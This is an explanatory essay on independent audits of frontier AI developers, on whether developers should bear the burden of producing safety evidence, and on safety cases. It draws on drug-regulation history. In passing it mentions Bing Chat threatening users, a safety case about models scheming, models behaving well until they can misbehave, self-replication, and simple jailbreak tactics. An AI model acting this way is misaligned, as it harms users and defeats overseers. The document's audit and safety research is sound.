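# Independent audits and the developer's duty to produce evidence that AI is safe

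## What is an independent audit of an AI developer?

An independent audit of an AI developer is a check, by people outside the company, on its claims about the safety of its systems and on how it builds and runs them. The auditors assess the company against criteria fixed in advance, using information that the public cannot see. Financial audits already work this way. An outside firm examines a company's private books and publishes an opinion that investors rely on. In AI, the idea applies mainly to the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines the practice in two parts. Outsiders rigorously verify what these developers claim about safety and security, and they also judge the developers' systems and conduct by relevant standards. Both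 parts depend on deep but secure access to information that the company doesn't publish.

### From training to release

A frontier model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. In the first phase of training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text, and often images, through the model and adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the material better. This takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. Engineers save snapshots, called checkpoints, along the way. The evidence from this phase is mostly records of what data went in, how much computing power the run used, and how the checkpoints scored on early tests.

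A second phase, post-training, turns the raw predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some of them. Testers can learn a lot by comparing a version that wasn't trained to refuse, which shows what the model can do, with the finished version, which shows how much of that users can access. The developer then tests for dangerous capabilities. Most frontier developers have a safety framework, a set of published rules on which capabilities they test for and what they do if they find one. Someone uses the test results to decide whether to release the model, and the developer then publishes a system card that reports the tests and safeguards.

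The product customers use combines the model with the developer's standing instructions, filters that screen requests and answers, connections to tools such as web search, and monitoring for abuse. Once the product is in use, logs, complaints and incident reports provide evidence that no test before release could supply. The product also keeps changing. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) point out in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that in less than a year, ChatGPT went from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, then gained the ability to read images, and then the ability to generate them. Developers also use some models internally without ever releasing them to customers. At each of these points, the developer is the first to hold the evidence, and it releases little beyond the system card.

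### Five kinds of check

Suppose an imaginary developer, Tarn, announces, "Our model refuses to help make weapons." Five kinds of check could apply to this claim, and people often confuse them.

An evaluation measures something about the model. For example, Tarn's staff might send it 2,000 requests for help with weapons and find that it refuses 99.4 per cent of them. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard vocabulary for this sort of work, calls this "testing", which means determining a characteristic by a set procedure. The test doesn't determine whether twelve failures in 2,000 are tolerable, which depends a good deal on what the twelve answers contained.

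Red-teamers look for faults by changing their approach whenever an attempt fails, whereas an evaluator asks a fixed set of questions. They might disguise a request as a film script or split it into ten harmless-looking questions. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes adversarial testing, which includes red-teaming, as simulating a hostile actor to find failures that are very unlikely and very severe. One successful attack would disprove Tarn's sentence as worded, but a week without one would be much weaker evidence for it, because the outcome depends on how skilled the attackers were and how long they had.

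Verification determines whether a particular statement is true. A verifier would ask Tarn for the raw record of the 2,000 answers, rerun some of them, and check that the tested model is the one on sale. ISO/IEC limit the term to events that have already occurred and results that already exist. A verifier can confirm the 99.4 per cent figure without judging whether the 2,000 requests were a good test.

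Certification is a formal statement by a third party that something meets stated requirements. Certifying Tarn's model would first require a standard for refusing weapons requests, and the certificate would name that standard and the version of the model. The certificate alone would not carry any legal guarantee. ISO/IEC calls such a statement a "declaration" when a company makes it about its own product, and Tarn's announcement is at most a declaration.

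An audit is the broadest of the five and can draw on all the others. The auditor gathers evidence and judges how far the subject of the audit meets requirements set beforehand. Tarn's auditor would first make the sentence precise by establishing which model and which weapons it covers, and whether the filters are on. The auditor would then study the test's design, commission new attacks, interview the people who approved the release, and find out what the company did about the twelve failures. The auditor ends by giving a reasoned opinion, which may or may not support a certificate.

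People in AI policy use the term "audit" more loosely than this. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) deliberately uses "third-party AI assessment" to cover audits and related assessments. Loose usage is more harmful when a company that has paid for one evaluation tells its customers it has passed an audit. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023), a survey of people who audit algorithms, warned that without shared standards such claims are hard to verify and may worsen harm.

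### Who does the checking

Auditors in every industry classify checks by who performs them. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, the first party is the organisation that provides the thing being checked, a second party has an interest in it as a user, and a third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest. Tarn's safety team performs a first-party check when it tests the model, and a bank performs a second-party check if it sends engineers to test the model before signing a contract.

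Writers on AI often classify auditors differently from ISO/IEC, and consultants paid by the developer are especially hard to place. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on AI audits in the European Union, counts contractors who sell audits to the developer as second parties, including the big accounting firms. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a consultant who acts for the developer and under its control is doing a first-party check. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) observe in *Outsider Oversight* that some people would call the same consultant a third party. The classification of regulators also varies. ISO/IEC count regulators who protect consumers as second parties, while *Outsider Oversight* gives the US Food and Drug Administration as an example of a third party.

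Using the plain words "internal", "commissioned" and "independent" avoids most of this trouble, provided that one also checks who chose the auditor, who pays, and who decides what the public may read. Raji and colleagues cite HireVue, a seller of AI hiring tools, which engaged the consultancy ORCAA to audit it. They use the conflicting accounts of that audit to show how a company can distort even an outsider's work when it controls publication.

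Internal auditors have a large advantage over outsiders in what they can examine. Raji and colleagues explained in 2020 that outsiders could generally only send inputs to a finished system and read the outputs, usually after it had already affected people. Employees could examine training data and intermediate models before launch, and could argue for abandoning a product. But they conceded that employees share an interest with the company they examine. Brundage and colleagues consider a company's internal audit department, however autonomous, too close to the company to give outsiders credible assurance, so they propose an outside auditor with close to an insider's access.

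### Model, product, organisation

An auditor can examine a model on its own, a product (the model with its filters, instructions and tools), or the whole organisation that makes them. Findings about one do not transfer to the others. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a part and drawing a conclusion about the whole.

Tarn could commit all of them while its best-known model passes every test. The company might run an unaudited second version for a large customer with the filters off. It might connect the audited model to a tool that carries out long tasks in small steps, none of which looks like a request for a weapon. An engineer might relax a filter setting the week after the auditors leave. Or the company might defend the public product well but keep the weights on a poorly guarded server, where a thief could steal them and run the model without any of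 the safeguards. Thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers, according to Brundage and colleagues.

Likewise, a bad result for a model does not necessarily mean that a product built on it is unsafe, because a model with alarming abilities may do little harm in a product with strong controls.

Manheim and colleagues add a technical reason for auditing more than the finished model. Someone can tamper with training data without leaving a visible trace in the model, so an auditor who wants to rule this out has to examine how the company collected and handled the data. They compare this with medicines and nuclear power, where inspectors oversee the whole process because inspecting the end product cannot establish that it is safe.

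Auditing an organisation takes far longer than testing a model, and an audit with such a broad scope can become vague. Raji and colleagues point to audits of companies' environmental and social conduct, which cover everything from carbon emissions to executive pay and can end up approving whatever the company was already doing. Auditing a whole developer therefore requires more precise criteria than testing one model, but fewer such criteria currently exist.

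### The steps of an audit

Procedures vary, but an audit of the kind that Brundage and colleagues describe goes through roughly these stages.

1. Scope and criteria. The parties agree which systems, risks and parts of the company the audit covers and what will count as passing. A mistake here is hard to repair later. New York City passed a law in 2021 that requires audits of AI hiring tools, and its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology.
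2. Access. A contract settles which documents, staff and versions of the model the auditor may see, and under what security. If the company refuses something without good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable inference, as financial auditors do.
3. Fieldwork. The auditors read internal records, interview staff, repeat some of the company's tests and run their own. Writing down the questions and measures before the results come in makes it harder to explain away a bad result afterwards.
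4. Draft and factual correction. The company reads a draft, corrects errors of fact and supplies evidence that the auditors missed. It also has every reason to push for softer conclusions at this point, so the auditors should keep a record of its objections and of their replies.
5. Opinion. The auditors state their conclusion, their reasons and reservations, what they left out and why, how much confidence the work supports, and what the company should fix.
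6. Publication. The board and senior executives get the full report, and in some cases a regulator does as well. The public gets a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair.
7. Follow-up. Someone checks whether the company made the repairs. The opinion should also list the conditions under which it holds, so that a new release or a serious incident reopens the matter.

### Following the rules and being safe

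An audit can hold a company to inadequate requirements and still meet the definition of an audit. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own rules or whether its system is safe. The difference is important because a company can follow its own rules and still have an unsafe system.

Suppose Tarn's safety framework requires staff to run the 2,000-question test before every release and the head of safety to sign the result. A compliance auditor would check the test records and signatures, find them in order, and give a clean opinion. A safety auditor would examine whether a determined person with some training in chemistry can get useful help from the product, and might find that they can even though Tarn followed its framework. Tarn could also have a safe product but fail to comply, for example because the head of safety forgot to sign.

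Compliance is much the easier of the two to audit, because the auditor checks whether records exist, and two competent auditors will usually agree about them. Such an audit is useful because it catches broken promises, but it also gives a company a reason to promise little. Brundage and colleagues imagine a developer whose only claim is that it "thought about safety before deploying this system". An auditor could verify that claim quickly, but doing so would benefit nobody, so they want auditors to apply standards from the law and industry best practice too. A narrow outside standard can be just as misleading. Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, advertised perfect accuracy across demographic groups, measured by a method it attributed to a civil liberties organisation. Raji and colleagues note that it was facing legal action in several jurisdictions at the time over how it had obtained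 images of people's faces.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no one has yet written generally accepted criteria for safety audits in enough detail. Someone has to decide how safe a system must be, and for what use. A developer can do part of that work by writing a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. This gives the auditor a specific argument to challenge. Without such an argument or a detailed outside standard, an auditor who declares a system safe is mostly offering a personal judgement.

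### Where the idea came from

The first audits of AI systems looked for bias, and outsiders carried them out without permission. In 2018 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published tests of commercial face-analysis systems and found far more errors for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Such audits came after release, when the harm had begun. In response, Raji and colleagues, most of them then at Google, published a procedure in 2020 for auditing a system from inside the company throughout its development. They wanted to close the "accountability gap", the difficulty of tracing a harm back to its source once a system is in use. Their procedure had five stages (scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection). It was a compliance audit in the terms above, with the company's own declared principles as the standard because no general one existed.

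Two years later Raji, with different co-authors, argued in *Outsider Oversight* that lawmakers had favoured such internal audits too heavily and should give outsiders access and protection. AI auditing was already a field of sorts. *Who Audits the Auditors?* catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations whose work involved AI audits or was directly relevant to them. Meanwhile, developers had begun to warn that their models might soon help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Outside testing of frontier models before release focused on those dangers and developed largely separately from the older work on bias.

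*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 with contributors from more than twenty organisations, brought the two lines together. Brundage and colleagues judged that auditing in their full sense did not yet exist. The closest they found was work such as a review by METR, an independent evaluator, of Anthropic's own report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. They placed this work on the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels, which rate how far an audit's conclusion can stand without relying on the company's word. By September 2026, the Center for Democracy and Technology had listed proposals for licensed private verifiers, a single testing body, government approval before release, and outside assessors stationed inside the companies. Illinois now has its own audit law.

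## Why should the developer have to produce the evidence?

An auditor can only check evidence that exists, and a frontier developer largely decides how much evidence about its models exists. Many people therefore want the law to put the "burden of proof" on developers. The phrase covers two different duties, and an argument for one does not automatically support the other.

### Two burdens

*Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), a US Supreme Court case about schooling, distinguishes the burden of production, which is the duty to present evidence, from the burden of persuasion, which determines who loses if the evidence is closely balanced.

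The duty to produce evidence and the duty to convince the decision-maker can fall on different parties. In US job-discrimination cases, an accused employer may have to produce a lawful reason for its decision, but the worker still has to convince the court that the employer discriminated. A law could make Tarn, the imaginary developer, hand over all its tests on weapons requests, yet still require a regulator to convince a court that the model is unsafe before blocking its release. A stricter law could require Tarn to convince the regulator that the model is safe. The two laws give different results only if the tests are inconclusive, in which case Tarn could release the model under the first law but would have to hold it under the second.

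In *Schaffer*, the parents of a boy with learning disabilities wanted their school district to pay for a private school. An administrative judge found the evidence close, held that the parents had the burden of persuasion, and ruled for the district. After a federal court moved the burden to the district, the same judge reconsidered, found the evidence evenly balanced, and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court put the burden back on whoever asks for the hearing, and remarked that very few cases are so evenly balanced. Inconclusive evidence is closer to the norm with frontier models, because no test yet rules out rare dangerous behaviour.

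The Court thought the parents' most plausible argument was that the school knew more than they did. It replied that Congress had already addressed this by letting parents see the school's records and obtain an independent expert's evaluation. Congress did not also change the rule for close cases. The same reasoning applies to AI. Tarn knows more than anyone else, which is a good reason to make it produce evidence and open its files to an auditor. Justifying a rule that Tarn also loses close cases requires considering the harm each kind of mistake would do.

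### When does release pay?

Suppose releasing Tarn's model brings society a benefit B if the model is safe and a loss L if it is dangerous, while withholding it has a value of zero. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, the expected value of release is (1 − p)B − pL, which is positive only if p is below B/(B + L).

With B = 1 and L = 100, the break-even point is 1/101, or about 1 per cent. At a 2 per cent chance of danger, release is worth 0.98 − 2 = −1.02, so Tarn should hold the model even though it is 98 per cent likely to be safe. At 0.5 per cent, release is worth 0.995 − 0.5 = 0.495, so Tarn should release the model and does not have to show that danger is impossible.

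Now suppose the evidence can't distinguish between 0.5 and 2 per cent, and the two seem equally plausible. Release then loses about 0.26 on average, so holding is the better default. This is the argument for putting the burden of persuasion on the developer, and it depends on L being much larger than B. If L and B were equal, the break-even point would be 50 per cent and the argument would mostly disappear.

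Suppose another round of testing would reveal whether the model is dangerous, but delaying the release would lose D in value. At a 0.5 per cent chance of danger, testing first is worth 0.995 − D, compared with 0.495 for immediate release. Testing is therefore better as long as the delay loses less than half the benefit, even though release was already justified. Real tests are weaker. Passing a test that misses half of all dangerous models would only lower a 2 per cent chance of danger to about 1.01 per cent, which is still just high enough that Tarn would have to hold the model. But holding a model can also do harm, for instance if it would have found security flaws in hospital software before criminals did. If that harm is H, the break-even point rises to (B + H)/(B + L), and H = 1 doubles it to about 2 per cent.

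In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) did a related calculation for medicines, using US figures on the burden of disease to work out how large a chance of approving an ineffective drug a trial should allow. They found that the usual limit of 2.5 per cent was far too strict for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no existing therapy in their analysis, and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer. The best limit was between 23.9 and 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer.

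AI has nothing like those disease statistics, so any limit involves a lot of guesswork about L. In *Affirmative safety* (2024), Wasil, Clymer and colleagues propose that regulators set a limit for each type of risk and that developers show they are below it. Their illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. By the formula above, a limit of 1 in 100,000 makes sense if the loss would be about 100,000 times the benefit.

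### The case for a duty on developers

The most common argument is that the developer knows the most and can test most cheaply. It has the model months before anyone else, along with the checkpoints, the training records and the computing power. An outsider would have to request files without knowing which ones matter. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Hay and Spier, 1997) describes the same problem in lawsuits, where a plaintiff may sift through piles of the defendant's documents and find nothing useful.

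Their economic model gives the duty only qualified support, though. A party with the burden of production presents evidence only when the evidence favours it. The expected cost of giving a party the burden is therefore the chance of favourable evidence multiplied by the cost of presenting it, and courts should choose the party with the lower expected cost. If only 2 models in 100 are dangerous, critics with the burden would have to present evidence twice, while developers with the burden would have to do so 98 times. The burden should therefore fall on developers only if presenting evidence costs them at least about 49 times less than it costs critics.

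But Hay and Spier assume that both sides already know what the evidence contains, and they leave out the harm a wrong decision could do. Neither simplification suits frontier AI. Tarn's critics can't obtain much of the evidence however much they spend, and the harm from a wrong decision could far exceed the cost of all the testing. The developer's exclusive access to that evidence is therefore a better argument for the duty than its ability to produce evidence more cheaply.

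Hay and Spier also show when a court can treat a company's silence as evidence against it. If the court knows that the company could have produced conclusive evidence in its own favour but did not, the court should conclude that the evidence was unfavourable, whatever level of confidence the law requires. The inference is much weaker if the company never ran the test.

Companies often have reasons not to produce evidence about the dangers of their products. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes common legal advice that warns companies against writing down dangers, because an opposing lawyer may later show the document to a jury. It also cites Microsoft's Bing Chat, which sometimes threatened users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues,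 2025) cites research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster.

Kierans and colleagues also argue that thorough records can reduce a careful company's liability, which would seem to make a legal duty less necessary. But records hurt a company that didn't act on what it found, and a company can't be sure before it tests that it will act. With a legal duty to test and document, it can't avoid that risk by choosing not to test.

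The developer also gains from release without bearing all of the possible loss. Suppose Tarn would collect 0.3 of the benefit of 1, and would go bankrupt after paying 5 of the loss of 100. It would break even at a 5.7 per cent chance of danger (0.3/5.3), so at a 2 per cent chance it would expect to profit from releasing a model that society should want held back. US nuclear law accepts such a gap. As Kierans and colleagues note, it caps the industry's liability for an accident at the insurance available, even though the damage could be greater.

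Supporters of a duty disagree about how far it should go. Casper and colleagues list fifteen goals for regulation, including registering models, assessing risks, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. These goals mostly concern producing evidence, and a developer could meet them and still release a model that worries everyone. Wasil and colleagues want developers to have to make a persuasive case that their models are safe. *Taking control* (2023) proposes prohibiting all development above a certain amount of computing power until the developer has given affirmative evidence of safety. It criticises companies' own scaling policies for reversing the burden of proof, because they allow a company to keep building larger models until testing reveals a danger. *Certified Safe* (2024) favours a government approval system, but recommends considerable groundwork before regulators apply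 it to frontier models.

### What happened with medicines

Supporters of the duty often point to US drug regulation. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006), an article in the magazine of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes how the country moved the burdens in three steps. Under a 1906 law, makers didn't have to submit anything before selling a drug, and the government had to show that a label was false and misleading before it could remove the product. A 1912 amendment required the government to prove intent to defraud as well when the false claim was that a drug cured a disease. The government lost its case against a former shirt salesman who sold an extract of horsetail weed as a diabetes treatment, even though it showed the jury the death certificates of diabetics who had taken it.

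Congress passed a stronger law in 1938, after a poisonous ingredient in a product called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed 107 people. Makers now had to show that a drug was safe before they sold it. But a drug could still go on sale by default if the FDA did not act within 60 days.

Thalidomide reached the FDA under these rules. Companies sold the sedative in 46 countries, and doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. Its sellers advertised it as completely safe until it was banned in November 1961, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, a review of the drug's history. The U.S. application went to Frances Kelsey. She was the FDA's newest reviewer, it was her second application, and her supervisors expected it to be easy, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). Kelsey refused to approve the drug because the company's safety evidence was more anecdotal than clinical.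 If she had let the 60 days run out, the drug would have gone on sale.

By then, thousands of children abroad were living with shortened or missing limbs. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012) reports that 17 children in the United States were also born with defects linked to thalidomide, because the company had already sent the drug to 1,200 physicians without the agency's knowledge. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of drugs for rare diseases, explains that the rules of the time let companies distribute unapproved drugs freely to qualified investigators if they labelled them as investigational.

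The 1962 amendments put both burdens on drug makers. The FDA now had to approve a drug before it could go on sale, and had 180 days to decide. Makers had to show that the drug was effective as well as safe, with evidence from adequate and well-controlled studies, and had to report serious side effects after approval.

However, Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the 1962 amendments sharply reduced innovation. Econlib, drawing on Peltzman's work, reports that companies introduced an average of 43 effective new drugs a year in the decade before 1962 and 16 a year in the decade after. Peltzman concluded that patients lost much more from missing good drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones, and put the net cost at the equivalent of a 5 to 10 per cent tax on drug purchases. More recently, *Peltzman Revisited* found that accelerated approval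 of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

Peltzman's estimate covers the requirements that Congress added in 1962, above all the duty to show that a drug works. Makers had had to show safety since 1938, so the estimate is a poor guide to the cost of a duty limited to safety. It does show that a slow regulator can do a great deal of harm. Congress and the FDA later accepted this to some extent, creating incentives for rare-disease drugs in 1983 and a quicker approval route for serious illnesses in 1992. Congress also introduced company fees that year, which let the FDA increase its reviewing staff by 60 per cent.

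As with medicines, buyers of AI can't judge safety for themselves, the maker has most of the data, and harm may appear only after wide use. Use can also begin before any formal release, as it did with the 1,200 physicians, because a developer can use a model internally or give it to selected customers.

The comparison with drugs fails in other respects. A drug is a fixed substance with a stated use and dose, whereas a model has countless uses and its developer may change it within weeks. Trial patients resemble future patients reasonably well, but people who attack a model invent new methods after the test is over. These differences make evidence about AI harder to gather, but two others make that evidence more important. A bad drug mainly harms those who take it (or, with thalidomide, their children), while a model that helps someone make a weapon could harm people who have never used it.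 And a drug's maker can withdraw it from pharmacies, but nobody can recall model weights once strangers have copied them.

### What if nobody can prove safety?

Opponents object that a developer can't prove a negative. Casper and colleagues quote the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think even estimating the probability of disaster from human-level general AI is meaningless, because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. If they are right, no one can calculate p in the formula above.

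Supporters reply that other dangerous industries don't prove safety either. Wasil and colleagues point out that nuclear reactor designs in the United States must show that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years. But nuclear engineers can calculate this frequency from the known failure rates of pumps and valves, and AI developers have no comparable components to work from. *Taking control* calls for the strictest duty but acknowledges that AI experts don't know how to show affirmative safety. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) likewise calls for strict adherence to an affirmative standard but accepts that watertight safety cases for very advanced models may be impossible before training.

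Together, those two positions would mean nobody could train such models until the science improved. Some supporters would welcome that, but a legislator who doesn't want that result should avoid setting a limit of 1 in 100,000 on the assumption that developers can meet it. The objection is much weaker against a duty to produce evidence, because a developer can always report what it tested, what it found and what it still doesn't know.

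### Lost benefits and small firms

The duty's downsides also depend on whether the law requires developers to produce evidence or to persuade. A duty to produce evidence takes staff time but causes little delay if the company would have run the tests anyway. Under a duty to persuade, society loses the benefit of every safe model whose developer can't make its case. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that such a duty could encourage developers to release models in phases, much as drug trials start with a few patients. Phased release would provide some of the benefit sooner and produce evidence from real use, but it only helps with harms that a small release would reveal and that the developer can still reverse.

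Competition is a harder problem. If a rival the law doesn't cover would release an equally dangerous model next month, holding back Tarn's model prevents little of the loss. The duty is most useful when it covers all the leading developers, or when the rivals it doesn't cover are well behind.

Critics also fear that the duty would entrench the largest companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers and testers over large revenues. Casper and colleagues reply that documentation is much less burdensome than limits on what a developer may build, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most demanding items on their list. This isn't fully convincing, since the commitments mainly show that the three leaders can afford to meet these requirements. A stronger reply is that the law can exempt small firms by setting a threshold of computing power or cost.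 Casper and colleagues accept that these are poor measures of danger, but for a duty to register or report, the worst result of a badly set threshold is some unnecessary paperwork. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* adds that evidence from the frontier developer could reduce the work for companies that build products on its models. A threshold offers little help to a new company that wants to compete at the frontier.

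### The evidence dilemma

Others object that lawmakers would be writing rules before they understand the risks. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he called for an approach based on empirical evidence. Seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani and Fei-Fei Li, argued the same year that the evidence for risks should meet a high standard before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily.

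Drug law gives this worry some support. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* argues that the 1962 amendments were a panicked response to a crisis and entrenched animal testing as the standard drug screen. Yet pregnant rats and mice, the usual laboratory animals, can take thalidomide without bearing deformed young, so the standard screen could have missed the drug that prompted the law.

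Waiting for more evidence before regulating has its own dangers. Casper and colleagues describe how the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries called for more research to delay regulation, and they find similar language in recent debates about AI. The resemblance doesn't prove that today's sceptics are wrong or insincere. More importantly, they argue that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone limits on what developers may build, but is a reason to hurry with rules that make developers test, document and report, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

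*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" in regulating AI. The technology changes so quickly that early rules may entrench ineffective policies, while late ones may leave society exposed to serious harm. Singer and colleagues see a way out in the approach of SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. The law trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and it empowers government bodies to verify the companies' claims.

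In the terms used above, "trust but verify" is mainly a duty of production. It avoids the mistake of fixing one test in law, and lawmakers can tighten it when they know more. Its weakness is that verification requires people with the skill and access to do it. Singer and colleagues acknowledge that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, and until it does, the state will rely more on trust than on verification. The approach also leaves open what should happen if a company discloses alarming or inconclusive evidence and wants to release the model anyway.

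### When the company writes the evidence

The more freedom a company has to design its own tests, the more easily it can design ones it will pass. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that under current safety frameworks the developer chooses the categories of risk, sets the thresholds and judges its own safeguards sufficient. The developer therefore decides which risks society should tolerate, even though its own conduct is in question.

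Part of the answer is to take some of those choices away from the company. Wasil and colleagues would have regulators choose the categories and limits, and leave the developer to show that it meets them. Another part is to make the evidence easier to challenge. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) draws on an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model was incapable of scheming, meaning secretly pursuing aims of its own. It recommends that the company be the named author of any safety case behind a release, because the company takes responsibility for the decision. The company should also disclose its remaining doubts, describe the setting in which people will use the model, and explain why it believes its test results will hold there.

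Kelsey's refusal shows that a reviewer can reject weak evidence even when the company has written all of it. But she had the authority to refuse, and Merrell, the applicant, was not paying her, whereas developers usually pay their auditors. A reviewer may also fail to notice a test that the company chose not to run. Casper and colleagues therefore propose protecting employees who report violations and letting courts compare a developer's records with those of its peers, so that courts could easily see if it had not run a test that every other company had.

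## What evidence should a developer have to produce?

A duty to produce evidence achieves little unless someone specifies which evidence the developer must produce. Tarn could deliver ten thousand pages about its model without helping an auditor judge whether the model is safe. Most of what it could deliver falls into seven types: capability tests, tests of safeguards, records of training and data, security records, monitoring logs and incident reports, governance records, and interviews with staff. Each type supports only some claims, so Tarn also has to explain how the evidence as a whole supports its conclusion.

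### Tests of the model and its safeguards

A capability test measures what a model can do, ideally using a version that doesn't refuse requests. Testers can't safely ask a model to build a weapon, so they set proxy tasks, which are safer but should be doable by anyone able to do the dangerous thing. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of answering basic questions about developing biological weapons. If the model does well, the developer has good evidence that the danger is real, but a poor result may only mean that the testers asked in the wrong way. They can reduce that doubt by training the model further on worked examples of the tasks and checking whether it still fails. They can also try easier versions of the tasks, because a model that fails those too is probably some distance from being dangerous. Even then, the result covers only the routes to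 harm that the testers thought of.

Safeguard tests measure how well refusals and filters withstand jailbreaking, which means attempts to get round them. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its model GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that the newer model resists those particular attacks better, but much weaker evidence that a determined attacker would fail. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made twenty attempts would have an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Filters or an account ban might stop that person sooner, so the developer needs to test its safeguards in combination as well as one at a time.

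### Records and people

Test results also depend on facts about the company that no test of the model can establish. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists records that an auditor could request at each stage of development, with a way to check each one.

Training and data records include the sources of the training material, logs of what the developer filtered out, and the history of changes to the code. An auditor can use them to confirm that the filters removed known types of harmful text, or to look for unauthorised changes. They are poor evidence of what information the model can produce, because the model may be able to infer a missing step from the harmless material that remains.

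Security records cover who can access the model's weights and what happened when someone tried to break in. Refusals and filters don't protect against a thief who has copied the weights, so any safety argument that relies on them also relies on these records. An auditor can establish that the controls exist and that they stopped past attacks, but a clean record doesn't rule out a theft that nobody noticed.

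Monitoring logs and incident reports are the best evidence of what people do with the product, but they contain only what the company detected and kept. Gomez and colleagues describe a hypothetical audit finding in which a company deleted conversations on its normal schedule before anyone could investigate an incident. They suggest keeping flagged conversations longer, for example 90 days. A year of logs without incidents could mean that nobody misused the model or that the monitoring was bad. An auditor can find out which by planting suspicious requests.

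Governance records, such as board minutes and written limits on risk, help an auditor judge whether the company acts on its evidence. Gomez and colleagues suggest looking for releases that went ahead despite a documented, unresolved safety concern, and for times when the safety framework stopped or changed a release. These records can't make up for bad tests, since a careful board can still approve a dangerous model if its staff give it the wrong results. But they stay useful for longer than test results, which go out of date fastest because people keep inventing new jailbreaks and better ways of prompting.

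An auditor can use interviews to learn about things nobody wrote down, such as a cancelled test or a deadline that cut the work short. Employees may forget things or protect their employer, so the auditor should use interviews mainly to decide which records to request next.

### Three ways to argue that a model is safe

Engineers in other dangerous industries combine such evidence in a safety case. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and makers of aircraft, cars and medical systems now use it too. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, which requires the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". A safety case covers one stated use and setting, so it proves little about any other.

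Clymer and colleagues compare the model to a robber and the harm to the theft of a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant, if he is in jail, or if he doesn't steal. Likewise, a developer can argue that its model is unable to do the harm, that safeguards prevent it, or that people can trust the model to behave well. (They add a fourth argument for much more advanced systems, which relies on the judgement of credible AI advisers.)

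An "unable" argument, which claims that the AI lacks the capability to cause the harm, is the simplest because it needs little evidence besides capability tests. It would also hold even if every safeguard failed.

In an argument from safeguards, the developer accepts that the model could do harm and has to show that attackers can't get round the safeguards or steal the weights. Safeguards such as monitoring the model and restricting what it can access can also limit harm that the model itself might try to do.

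To argue that people can trust the model, the developer has to show that it behaves well in a wide range of situations and will keep doing so after release. Users will collectively try far more requests than the testers did, and a rare one that no test included may set off terrible behaviour. The model might also behave well only until it has a good opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues thought that justifying trust in advanced systems would probably require fundamental advances in research.

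### Why "unable" arguments are running out

The first published examples of safety cases for frontier models relied on the model lacking dangerous capabilities. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a case that lists such capabilities and presents evidence that the model has none of them. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and what is now the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), does the same in more detail for cyberattacks. It identifies ways a model could help attackers, derives proxy tasks from them, and connects the test results to the main claim.

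In 2024, Clymer and colleagues rated this kind of argument as strong and practical but expected it to scale badly. They reasoned that a model able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably also have some dangerous abilities, such as earning enough money online to run copies of itself.

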